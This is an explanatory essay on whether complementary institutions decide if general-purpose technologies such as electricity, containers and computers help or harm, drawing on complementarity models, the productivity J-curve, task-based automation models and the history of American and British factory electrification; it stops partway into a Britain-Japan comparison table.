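# Do complementary institutions decide whether a general-purpose technology helps or harms?

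## What the question asks

A general-purpose technology is one that firms and households use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that makes further inventions possible. Electricity is the usual example. American factories bought electric motors for decades before the motors did much for productivity. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the growth of American manufacturing output, relative to the labor and capital used, at under 1 percent a year for about three decades, then at over 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Electricity already supplied just over half of the power in American manufacturing in 1919.

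Economists call this measure total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined. If a factory's output grows 4 percent in a year while its labor and capital together grow 3 percent, its total factor productivity grows 1 percent. Because the figure is a remainder, it includes the effect of anything economists do not count as an input, such as a better floor plan.

The shipping container, the computer and the car each brought large gains in some places and eras, and small gains or serious harm in others. The question is how much of that difference came from the institutions around the technology. It has become practical again because many economists expect artificial intelligence to be another such technology. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, considers AI a likely general-purpose technology and expects its full effects to come only after a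 broad reorganization of the economy, as those of steam did.

### Complements, institutions and safeguards

A complement to a technology makes it more valuable. The standard example is the redesigned factory. Once each machine had its own motor, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of along an overhead shaft, and this layout made the motors more valuable.

An institution is a lasting rule, organization or agreement that shapes behavior, such as a regulator, a school system, a union contract or liability law. A safeguard is an institution that limits a technology's harm or spreads its gains, whether or not it raises output. A seat-belt law is a safeguard because it saves lives, even though it doesn't make delivery companies more productive. Some institutions are both complements and safeguards. A wiring code, for example, may prevent fires and also persuade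 nervous householders to connect to the electricity supply.

Many complements are not institutions. In Britain's electricity supply, for example, the Central Electricity Board was an institution, but the national grid was infrastructure. British suppliers ran on 17 different frequencies in the early 1920s, according to *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023). Engineers knew how to build a wide network, and the northeast of England already had one, but towns were proud of their own power stations and converting generators cost money. Parliament created the board in 1926 and gave it the authority to impose a single frequency. Most of the grid was built between 1929 and 1933.

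Skills are what workers know and can do, and management is how a firm arranges their work. American employers in the 1920s wanted workers who could read and do arithmetic well enough to keep learning new routines, and in David and Wright's account they treated a high-school diploma as a sign of this ability. In this example, the school system was the institution, literacy was the skill, and the hiring policy was part of management.

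*Nobel Lecture* (Acemoglu, 2025) defines institutions more broadly, as all the economic arrangements that shape incentives and opportunities, including public education and market regulation, along with the political arrangements that distribute power. That breadth suits comparisons of whole countries over centuries, but it is less useful for studying a single technology. If schools, grids and factory layouts all count as institutions, then "institutions made the difference" is true almost by definition, and a government that wants to act on it does not know whether to pass a law, build power lines or train foremen.

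### Four ways to help or harm

"Helps or harms" covers at least four outcomes: how large the gains are, how soon they come, who receives them, and what damage others suffer. A complementary institution can change one of these without changing the rest.

By the end of the 1930s British factories had electrified about as far as American ones, and they had done it faster because Britain could copy a system the Americans had worked out by trial and error. But the productivity gains were smaller. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, which was better than before 1914 but far short of American growth in the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that schooling and management experience account for part of the gap. But the two countries also differed in many other ways. Britain had lost export markets and was struggling with an overvalued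 pound.

Who receives the gains is a separate question. Kishtainy describes how, after mechanized weaving arrived, many hand-loom weavers in nineteenth-century Manchester worked 18-hour days for collapsing wages. Output per worker in Britain was rising, but real wages stagnated until about the middle of the century. Economists call the underlying mechanism the displacement effect, in which demand for labor falls as machines take over tasks that people did. Investors can lose out too. Cave and colleagues cite estimates that the return on capital in British railways fell from 5.6 percent in the early 1870s to about 4.5 percent in the early 1900s. On average, the return was below the cost of capital, and passengers and shippers received much of the benefit.

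A general-purpose technology can also harm people who never bought the product, such as a pedestrian hit by a car or a family downwind of a coal-fired power plant. A rule on smokestacks can save lives in that family's town without changing the plant's output. Anyone who asks only whether electricity raised productivity will miss that benefit.

A technology can help by one measure and harm by another in the same town and decade. Most of the disagreements below are easier to resolve once it is clear which outcome each side means.

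### Three rival positions

On the determinist view, the technology decides the outcome and institutions affect only when it arrives. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a bold version of this view in *The future of AI is already written*, on behalf of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the rough course of technology, and that barriers "only delay the inevitable".

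Barnett and colleagues draw their evidence largely from invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminum in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Spanish who reached Mexico in 1519 met a society that had developed separately from theirs for over 10,000 years and had irrigation, currency and tax officials. Barnett and colleagues also address counterexamples. They say the United States nearly gave up nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price, whereas nuclear weapons have no substitute and many countries built them. They also argue that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little.

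That is decent evidence that somebody was going to smelt aluminum cheaply, but it is hardly any evidence about wages in the smelters or fumes over the neighboring farms, which are two of the four outcomes. The argument is also hard to test, because when a government holds back a technology, its defenders can say afterwards that there was a good substitute or that not enough time has passed. Drago, the co-founder of another AI company, rejects the determinism outright in a reply, *Technocalvinism*, and argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others.

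Even if institutions affected only when a country adopts a technology, that could matter a great deal. In the model of Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, a country that adopts slowly ends up poorer and further behind the leaders, although it grows as fast as they do in the long run. If the leaders grow at 2 percent a year and a country stays thirty years behind them, its income will stay about 45 percent below theirs.

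The institutionalist view goes further and holds that the same technology can enrich most people under one set of institutions and impoverish many of them under another. Acemoglu is its best-known defender. He criticizes many economists for trusting in a "productivity bandwagon", in which better technology makes firms want more workers and competition for workers pushes up pay. According to the summary of his lecture in Markus' Academy's *Power and Progress*, pay rises broadly only if the new technology makes workers more productive, rather than merely replacing them, and if institutions favor sharing. In *Daron Acemoglu delivers remarks at 2024 Nobel banquet*, he said that shared prosperity "has never been an automatic process".

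His Nobel lecture plots income per person against a World Bank index of the rule of law. The index accounts for 56 percent of the variation across countries in the logarithm of income, and a country one point higher on it is typically about two and a half times as rich. The chart cannot show whether the rule of law raises income or higher income strengthens the rule of law.

On the reverse-causation view, good institutions are largely products of technology and wealth. Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004), in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?*, ask whether growth and rising skills lead countries to improve their institutions, and they doubt that the usual indicators of institutional quality can show that institutions cause growth. Two historical cases in which the technology came before the institution offer some support. In Cave and colleagues' account, the railways' control of transport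 produced a powerful trust, which led to the first effective antitrust laws. American voters became more willing to pay for public high schools partly because employers began to hire by diploma.

Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson had already tried to get around this problem in 2001 by using the death rates of European colonists. These had shaped countries' institutions long ago, and today's wealth could not have caused them. Where disease killed 10 percent of the newcomers a year, and in places 50 percent, few Europeans settled, and the colonizers more often built institutions for extracting wealth from the population. Where many settled, they demanded rights for themselves, and these institutions lasted. The reasoning holds only if the old death rates affect present income through institutions alone. But settlers also brought schooling, and skill is the rival cause that Glaeser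 and colleagues have in mind. Acemoglu's own scheme also includes the feedback, since the distribution of resources today helps determine later political institutions.

If determinists are right, places with different rules should eventually have similar wages and accident rates, as well as similar numbers of motors. If institutionalists are right, places with the same technology and similar incomes should show lasting differences, especially where the rules arrived for reasons unrelated to the technology. If causation mainly runs in reverse, institutions should change after adoption or income does, and the apparent benefit of a good institution should shrink once researchers compare places that were equally rich and equally schooled beforehand. The views are partly compatible, since determinists could be right that containers were bound to come, for example, even if they were wrong about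 what would happen to the dockers.

### Which technologies count

Public electricity supply dates from 1882, when Thomas Edison's station in New York began selling current. Container shipping began in 1956 with a sailing from Newark to Houston. International standards followed in 1965, and containers entered international trade the year after. Karl Benz patented his motor car in 1886, and Henry Ford's moving assembly line turned cars into a mass product from 1913. The computer is harder to date. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, say that it was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, without dating the change.

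They set six tests for a general-purpose technology. It must work with a cluster of supporting technologies, enable a cluster of further inventions, and help transform economic and often social life. It must also have no close substitute and a wide range of applications, and it must start out crude and improve. From these tests they draw two definitions that differ in a few words. The strict one requires "many uses" across most of the economy, and the broad one requires only that the technology be "widely used" there.

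Electricity and computers pass both the strict and the broad definition. Cars fail the strict one because they have a single generic use, moving people and goods, but they pass the broad one, where Bekar and colleagues place them. Bekar and colleagues do not discuss containers, but their tests can be applied. A container also has a single generic use, so it fails the strict definition, and it is a borderline case under the broad one. The cranes, ships, trucks and trains around it form a supporting cluster, and supply chains worldwide depend on it. But dockers could always load cargo piece by piece, though slowly and expensively, and much of a modern economy consists of services that don't use containers. Containers are still worth studying here because researchers can date their arrival country by country, which is possible for few technologies.

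David and Wright worried in 1999 that lists of general-purpose technologies "may be getting out of hand", because history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. They suggested ranking the entries and treating some as branches of deeper breakthroughs. The lists have not got shorter since then, and the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering. Cave and colleagues add the British penny post of 1840. Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General Purpose Technologies* (2005) takes a narrower view, singling out electricity and information technology as perhaps the two most important so far.

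The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. He points out that the cotton gin had large effects despite having only one purpose, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes but trivial effects. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen fails their test because it has close substitutes. Cave and colleagues reject that test, arguing that gas competed hard with electricity in British kitchens in the 1930s and that nobody doubts electricity belongs in the category. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tried to settle electricity's status with patents, and found that later electrical patents drew citations from a narrower range of industries than chemical patents did. Bekar and colleagues answer that patents for radios or computers rarely cite electricity, even though the devices depend on it completely, and that most of the redesign of factories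 around electricity was never patented.

If technologies are classed as general-purpose because they had large effects, a study of them will find large effects, since the failures were excluded from the start. Bekar and colleagues avoid this by defining the category by a technology's features instead of its results. Lasers meet all six of their criteria but caused no great upheaval, because in their view lasers fitted into the existing economy. Some general-purpose technologies may therefore need few new complements.

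### Kinds of evidence

The evidence comes in several kinds, each with strengths and limits. Economic models show how a complement could work if their assumptions hold. Comparative history covers whole countries over decades, but countries differ in many ways at once, and Cave and colleagues warn that the order of events does not establish cause. They add that a base case is often missing. One estimate of what passenger railways saved Britain in 1865 was either 2.1 or 5.8 percent of national income, depending on how much the estimator thought comfort was worth. Natural experiments, in which an event outside the researcher's control exposes some places to a change and spares others, allow fairer comparisons, but only where such an event happened. Randomized trials allow the fairest comparisons, but researchers can randomly choose which villages get a power line, not which countries get a parliament,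 and a trial of a few years cannot capture a factory redesign that takes thirty. Company data show which firms gain from computers, but not whether their management practices caused the gain. Worker records track the losses of people displaced by a technology, which company accounts leave out, and accident and pollution records track harm to bystanders, but neither measures what everyone else gained. A finding deserves more trust when two methods with different weaknesses support it, and no single method covers all four outcomes.

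## What economic models say about complements

Two things are complements when each raises the payoff from the other, as electric motors and a new factory layout do. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts built this idea into a framework for studying firms in the early 1990s. Ennen and Richter's *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts* reviews the research that followed. Whether two things are complements can be tested by comparing four numbers: the payoffs with neither, with each alone, and with both.

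### The test for a complement

Suppose a factory owner can replace an overhead shaft with electric motors, rearrange the floor, do both, or do neither. The yearly profit from each choice, in thousands of dollars, would be as follows.

| | Old layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead shaft | 100 | 97 |
| Electric motors | 95 | 120 |

Motors alone lower profit from 100 to 95, and a new layout alone lowers it to 97. If these effects added up, doing both would leave a profit of 92. The actual profit is 120, which is 28 higher (120 − 95 − 97 + 100 = 28). Economists call this difference the interaction, and the two changes are complements if it is positive. The interaction is also the difference between what motors add to profit under the new layout (23) and under the old one (−5).

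An owner who tries the changes one at a time will see a loss each time and will probably give up. Similarly, a researcher could run a randomized trial that gives factories motors without changing their floor plans, correctly measure an effect of −5, and wrongly conclude that motors are useless to factories.

Adopting one complement without the other doesn't always reduce profit. If motors alone raised profit to 105 and a new layout alone raised it to 104, the interaction would still be positive, at 11, but the owner could make the changes in either order and profit at every step. So complements explain why a technology takes decades to pay off only if the intermediate steps lose money or nobody yet knows what the other half of the combination is.

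To test whether more than two changes complement one another, it is enough to check every pair while holding everything else fixed, according to a theorem by Donald Topkis set out in MIT lecture notes. Three yes-or-no changes make three pairs, and each pair must be checked with the third change absent and with it present, which makes six comparisons. Skipping some of them can hide a complementarity. In *The Extroverted Firm*, Tambe, Hitt and Brynjolfsson (2011) studied computers, decentralized decision-making and attention to the world outside the firm. Companies with all three were significantly more productive, while companies with only one or two did no better than companies with none. A comparison limited to inward-looking companies would have shown no sign that computers and decentralization complemented each other.

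A real factory has only one layout at a time, so researchers can observe only one of the four profit figures above. They have to estimate the other three from other firms, which may differ in ways that matter. Porter and Siggelkow point out in *Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* that the interaction itself can also depend on context. Combining motors with a new layout might add 28 extra in a car plant and nothing extra in a shipyard. The theory provides a test for complements, but the size of any interaction has to come from data, such as the company records that Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen used to study computers and management.

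### Makers and users waiting for each other

In the factory example, one owner controls both changes. With a general-purpose technology, one group of firms makes the technology and many others must work out what to do with it. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg built their 1995 account of general-purpose technologies around this split. As Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe it in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, a better motor makes its users' research more productive, and the users' inventions give the motor makers a reason to improve the motor again. This loop can sustain growth for a long time. Economists use the term co-invention for the new products and ways of working that users must devise before they benefit from the technology.

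The same loop can fail to start. Suppose a motor maker can spend 10 on a better motor and a manufacturer can spend 10 on redesigning its plant. If both invest, the result is worth 30, which they split equally, so each gains 5 after costs. If only one invests, the result is worth 8, also split equally, so the investor loses 6. Neither side wants to go first, so both may wait indefinitely, even though each would gain if both invested. A credible promise to invest by either side would solve this coordination problem.

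If investing costs each firm 12 instead, the two could still gain 6 together. But a firm that expects the other to invest now earns 3 by investing and 4 by holding back, because it bears the full cost of its own investment and gets only half the benefit. A promise is therefore no longer enough, and the firms need a binding contract, a common owner, or an outside body that can compel or pay them. Britain's Central Electricity Board was such a body when it imposed one frequency on towns that had each preferred their own. In models like this, the main role of institutions is to get people to make complementary investments that would not pay them individually.

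Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model leaves open which users will move first. In much of the later research, it is those with the lowest co-invention costs, and evidence on computers fits this fairly well. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study by Dranove and colleagues in which hospitals in cities with many health-technology workers cut their costs some years after adopting electronic medical records. Hospitals without this complement to the technology saw little benefit and still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption.

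Adoption depends on a technology's benefits as well as its cost. Agrawal and colleagues revisit Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein's study of 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. Establishments in big cities were more likely to adopt complicated internet systems, as the co-invention account predicts. But they were slightly less likely to adopt email and web browsing, probably because easy communication is worth more to a firm far from its customers and suppliers. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that economists have paid too much attention to what general-purpose technologies have in common and too little to what each one is good for. Nearly all of this work starts with a technology that already exists, and Agrawal and colleagues concede that economic models offer little insight into when the next big one will arrive.

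### The slow phase and the J-curve

If complements take years to build, a new technology may lower an economy's output before raising it. Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg modeled this in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998). A new general-purpose technology arrives, but firms can't use it profitably until enough compatible components exist, and components made for the old technology don't fit. At first, firms keep producing with the old technology while some workers leave production to develop the new components. Output in the model falls because of this move, according to *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth*. Once there are enough components, producers switch to the new technology and growth picks up. Then another technology arrives and the cycle repeats.

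In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, the slump comes before the growth, so a fall in productivity soon after a major invention is compatible with large gains later on. In a second paper, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (1998), they let industries adopt the technology one at a time and applied the model to the transistor. Each new group of users sets off its own small cycle of slowdown and growth, and growth becomes sustained only after a series of these cycles.

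Helpman and Trajtenberg simulated the first model with a wide range of assumed values, so it cannot be used to predict how deep the slump should be or how long it should last. They describe the productivity record of electrification only as possible support. The two best-documented cases differ a good deal, since Jovanovic and Rousseau find a stronger productivity slowdown in the computer era than in the electrical one.

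Part of the slump may also be a measurement error. Workers who switch from making goods to developing components or redesigning a plant still produce something valuable, but official statistics often miss it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) analyzes the effects of this omission.

A factory uses labor and machines worth 200 a year to make goods worth 200, so its recorded total factor productivity is 1. In years 2 and 3, the owner moves labor worth 10 a year off the production line to redesign the floor, and sales drop to 190. From year 4, the redesigned floor raises sales to 204 a year.

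| Year | Goods sold | Unrecorded redesign work | Recorded inputs | Unrecorded input (the redesign) | Recorded productivity | Corrected productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 190 | 10 | 200 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 190 | 10 | 200 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 204 | 0 | 200 | 4 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

Recorded productivity falls by 5 percent and then rises by more than 7 percent, but both changes come from the bookkeeping, and the corrected figure stays constant. In years 2 and 3, the records count the 190 of goods the factory produced but not the 10 of redesign. From year 4, the factory uses a piece of capital, the new floor plan, that the accounts leave out. The redesign is still a decent investment, since the owner spent 20 and gains 4 a year. Plotted over time, recorded productivity forms a J-shaped curve, dipping and then climbing above its starting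 point.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to American data. Adjusting for the unrecorded investment that went with computer hardware and software, they found that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures. In slides, Syverson (2022) puts the 2016 gap at 3.7 percent for hardware and 12.4 percent for software. The hardware error built up over almost 50 years, or less than a tenth of a percent a year. The dip is over for hardware, and official statistics have lately overstated productivity growth. Syverson is less sure about software, saying only that the first half of the curve might be over.

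In the factory example, the corrected figure is higher than the recorded one only while unrecorded investment exceeds unrecorded returns. The official level was still 15.9 percent too low in 2017, which by the same logic suggests that firms were still putting more into hidden capital than they were getting out of it.

How far to trust the number depends on how much unrecorded investment went with each dollar spent on computers, which nobody observes directly. The amount could well be large. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, in *IT, Organization and Labor Demand*, judged that the full cluster of spending, including the time and effort of reorganizing, was probably much larger than the spending on the computers, and harder to measure. A more serious problem is that a J-curve can be used to excuse almost any disappointing technology for a while, since productivity is weak at first whether the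 technology is slow to pay off or has little value. If a technology's complements are paying off, recorded productivity should eventually grow faster than true productivity. If that never happens after several decades, the more likely explanation is that the technology was not worth much.

### What happens to demand for workers

The models so far concern how much a technology adds to output, and when. Acemoglu and his frequent co-author Pascual Restrepo model its effect on the demand for labor. *Automation* (Restrepo 2023) reviews their task model, in which a firm that makes cars must complete many tasks, such as buying parts, welding and assembling, and gives each one to people or machines, whichever does it more cheaply. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which is the displacement effect. It also has a productivity effect, because the product becomes cheaper and customers buy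 more of it or spend the savings on something else.

Suppose an industry's product costs 100 to make, of which 60 is pay. New machines take over tasks that accounted for 6 of the 60. Pay per unit is now 54, so the industry must sell about 11 percent more units to need as much labor as before. If the machines do those tasks for 1, the product's cost falls to 95, and customers might well buy 11 percent more. If the machines do them for 5.5, the cost falls only to 99.5, and a price cut of half a percent won't bring in 11 percent more sales. The workers lose the same tasks in both cases. Customers can spend their savings on other products, which makes up some of the lost demand for labor, but a saving of half a percent adds little.

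Acemoglu and Restrepo call the second kind of technology "so-so" automation. It is good enough for firms to adopt but not good enough to create much new demand. According to a summary by IZA, a labor economics institute, they argue that it reduces labor demand because it displaces workers without large productivity gains. Workers can therefore be worse off with a mediocre technology than with an excellent one. In an MIT Sloan article, Acemoglu gives the example of Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant, which caused delays and malfunctions and which Elon Musk later called a mistake. The example doesn't quite fit the model, because firms in the model automate a task only if it saves them money, and Tesla seems to have misjudged whether it would.

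The third part of the account is that technology also creates new tasks that people do better than machines. This "reinstatement" raises the demand for labor, and it has been large over the long run. In support, *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by Autor and colleagues that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The figure does not show whether the new jobs went to the people who lost the old ones. That depends on schools, retraining and the ease of moving. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* (Acemoglu and Restrepo) lists a mismatch between workers' skills and the new technology as one reason the gains from automation are smaller than they could be.

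Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, attribute the slower growth of American employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth. Nobody counts tasks as they move between people and machines, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer the movement from changes in industry-level data. The inference is only as reliable as their model, and other economists could break down the same changes differently.

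Restrepo's review also identifies evidence that could mislead. Firms that automate often grow and hire relative to their competitors, but this does not show that automation creates jobs. The model predicts the same pattern even when automation reduces overall employment, because the adopter undercuts its rivals, takes their customers and hires a few people while the rivals lay off many. Rising sales per worker is also a poor sign of success. A firm that replaces half its staff with machines costing nearly as much as their pay will double its sales per worker while saving almost nothing. In the model, when productivity gains are modest, real wages fall for displaced workers who cannot move to other tasks.

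In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden improvement in AI immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent, and hours recover later as existing firms expand and new products arrive. If the same improvement is spread over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. Whether hours end up higher or lower in the long run depends on how much less people choose to work as they become richer. American jobs data through early 2026 show no difference between industries more and less exposed to language models. Esposito and Zhang note that their model predicts this, given how gradually firms have adopted AI, but that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

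### Where the sign comes from

None of these models has yet included anyone outside the market. In the earlier example, the factory owner gained 20 from motors and a new layout together. If the change also costs displaced workers 12 in lost pay and causes the neighbors 15 in losses from fires and illness, the owner will still go ahead because he doesn't bear those losses, but society as a whole will lose 7.

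Now suppose a guard on the machinery costs 4 and would cut the neighbors' loss from 15 to 3, and retraining costs 3 and would cut the workers' loss from 12 to 4. The owner pays for whichever of these the law requires.

| | No safeguards | Guard only | Retraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 20 | 16 | 17 | 13 |
| Workers | −12 | −12 | −4 | −4 |
| Neighbors | −15 | −3 | −15 | −3 |
| Society | −7 | 1 | −2 | 6 |

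Society gains 6 with both safeguards. The motors and layout are the same in every column. The guard alone turns the loss into a small gain. Retraining alone does not, though it is still worth its price. On the owner's books, the two safeguards are only a cost of 7.

Without the new layout, the owner would have lost 5 on the motors and would not have bought them, so nobody would have been helped or hurt. This complement created the gain of 20, but it also led to the harm by making the motors profitable to install. A better complement could in principle have made the total positive. If the gain had been 30, society would have come out 3 ahead without safeguards, though the workers and neighbors would have lost just as much. In this arithmetic, complements set the size of the gain, while safeguards determine how much harm comes with it. The amount of harm often determines whether the total is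 positive.

The example's result depends on its numbers, which were chosen to make a point. If the two safeguards together had cost 14 instead of 7, society would have lost 1 even with both in place. Adding up the column also treats a dollar lost by a weaver as equal to a dollar gained by a mill owner, and puts a price on illness. Someone who rejects either step could object even to the last column, because workers and neighbors are still worse off by 7 between them. The owner could compensate them in full and keep 6, but nothing in the model requires it.

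The arithmetic also doesn't explain how the guard comes to be adopted. A liability law might be enough, because an owner who had to pay for the neighbors' losses would choose to spend 4 to avoid paying 12. Otherwise legislators have to pass a rule, and the owner, whose profit falls from 20 to 13, has the most to lose from it. These models leave out the politics that determine whether legislators act anyway, and after how many years of fires.

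## Comparative history of factory electrification

The factory owner in the models could compare four profit figures before choosing, but American owners after 1880 had to discover them by trial. They took about forty years to learn how much more a motor was worth in a building designed around it. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) reconstructs the process from engineering journals, textbooks and the debates of technical societies. Electricity also reached rural homes, but the productivity figures for factories are more detailed.

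### From one engine to many motors

In a typical factory in 1880, one steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel "line shafts", usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work followed. Belts also ran between floors through holes in the ceiling, which could let fire spread. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working. Estimates of the power lost in turning them ranged from about a third to three-quarters of the power supplied.

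Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. For some years they just replaced the engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The power came by wire from a dam upriver, but the factory floor was unchanged.

Under "group drive", which spread from the 1890s, each motor turned a short shaft that served one set of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Managers could stop one department without stopping the rest, and a workshop could face in any direction. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory had six wings at right angles to the main building, which belts from a central shaft could hardly have served. Fire was also less of a danger without holes in the floors for belts, and many manufacturers paid lower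 insurance premiums. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so the saving was worth less than 1 percent of that cost.

"Unit drive" gave each machine its own motor. It usually cost more to install than group drive, in which several machines shared a motor, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Separate motors often needed five to seven times the total capacity of a shared one. But unit drive eliminated the overhead shafts. Long shafts had wasted power, which favored compact buildings with stacked floors, and the walls and roof had to carry their weight. Without them, a company could build a light, single-story factory and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Materials then moved forward through the plant instead of back and forth between departments. Cranes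 could travel through the space that belts had filled. An owner could add a department without rehanging any shafts, and when a motor failed, only one machine stopped.

In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports of electric driving. Many put the gain in output at 20 to 30 percent or more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from satisfied customers, and several of Devine's sources made or sold electrical equipment, so the figures may well be too high. But buyers agreed with sellers that the gain did not depend on saving power. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

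### Why the payoff waited until the 1920s

Engineers were describing these gains by 1901, but unit drive did not become the usual method until after the First World War. One obstacle was that toolmakers built machines with pulleys for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their range to individual motors. Another obstacle was the supply of power. In 1909 manufacturers generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity on site, which many small firms could not afford to do. By 1919 power companies supplied the electricity for 57 percent of motor capacity.

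David and Wright attribute the slow change mainly to old buildings. A shaft-driven plant in good repair still earned money, and its owner could not get the full benefit of motors without abandoning it. Adding motors without changing the layout was unprofitable in the models' example, but many firms did only that. Factories could change quickly only when companies were building many new ones, as they were in the 1920s.

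Some early coordination did not need government. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation work for free. The company was paying for part of its customers' co-invention, since a factory that used its motors well would buy more current.

The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in 1990 by comparing the computer with the dynamo, the generator that supplied the current. He argued that people who were disappointed in computers were judging them too early. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer treatment, he stresses that the transition from one system to the next depends on its own history and could have gone differently. The delay is well established, but its dating is approximate because nobody surveyed which kind of drive factories used. Devine infers the spread of unit drive from the technical literature,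 machine tool design and the growth of the power companies.

### The American surge and its institutions

In 1899, electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power capacity that drove American factory machinery. Their share rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929, as manufacturing productivity surged. In the index figures Devine reproduces, manufacturing output rose 64 percent over that decade, while hours of work fell 5 percent and capital rose 8 percent.

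*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) finds that productivity growth accelerated in the 1920s in 13 of 14 industry groups. The exception, transportation equipment, had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade. Capital per unit of output had been rising in most industries before 1919, but in the 1920s it fell in 15 of 17, and it fell more where electrification went further. This makes a common cause likely, and electricity is an obvious candidate, though industries that were easy to reorganize may also have been the first to buy motors.

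David and Wright do not think electricity was enough. They credit four changes in the surrounding institutions:

- State regulation of power companies largely freed them from town governments. Holding companies could then raise capital for large regional networks, and the real price of power fell substantially after about 1914 to 1917.
- Mass immigration from Europe ended. It had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, until the war blocked it and Congress then restricted it by law. Measured against general prices, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier.
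- Employers adopted what David and Wright call a high-wage path, with stricter hiring and fewer departures. Reliable workers were worth more in an electrified plant, because one careless operator could disrupt a continuous flow.
- High schools were turning out many more of the graduates whom employers preferred, though they did not teach the specific skills of the new factories.

Other changes at the time could have produced some of this growth. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, discusses the historian Alfred Chandler's view that the rise of large companies run by salaried managers raised productivity after the war. Over about five years in the 1920s, Henry Ford's company cut the time it took to turn ore in the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4 by taking control of mines, glassworks and freight. Only part of that reduction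 depended on how its machines were powered.

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) pose a more direct challenge in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, which recalculates American productivity for 38 industries between 1899 and 1941. They find that manufacturing produced about three-quarters of the private economy's productivity growth in the 1920s, although it made up only about a quarter of the economy. But they reject the claim that electricity raised productivity through spillovers, which are gains beyond those firms paid for when they bought motors, such as what they learned from one another's layouts.

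The estimated contribution of electrification to growth depends heavily on spillovers. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding 2021) cites an earlier estimate by Nicholas Crafts that electrification added 0.98 percentage points a year to growth in American output per person in the 1920s, or 47 percent of the total. Without spillovers, it would have added only about 0.3 points, or roughly a seventh. Bakker and colleagues, including Crafts, tested for spillovers by examining whether productivity accelerated more in manufacturing industries that added more electric motor power per hour of labor. They advise caution because economists have no agreed method for measuring spillovers. The test could also understate the benefit of redesigning factories, because motor power doesn't reliably distinguish redesigned factories from old ones with new motors.

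The share of Americans aged 14 to 17 attending high school rose from 11 percent in 1900 to 68 percent in 1938. Bakker and colleagues count better-educated workers as an increase in labor, where earlier estimates had left much of the improvement in the unexplained remainder. Counted this way, the improvement in the workforce accounts for 26 percent of the growth in output per hour between 1899 and 1941, instead of 10 percent. So education mattered, but it is less clear that it mattered because of electricity. Across industries in the 1920s, growth in the quality of the workforce was almost uncorrelated (0.03) with the productivity growth that remained unexplained. That is only weak evidence against David and Wright, because they would expect schooling to help most where electrification went furthest, and a simple correlation across all industries doesn't test for that.

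### Britain and Japan

British factories had matched American ones in electric power by the end of the 1930s, but productivity did not surge in Britain as it had in the United States, which suggests that more than motors mattered.

| Country | Period | Growth of total factor productivity in manufacturing (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1909–1919 | 0.2 |
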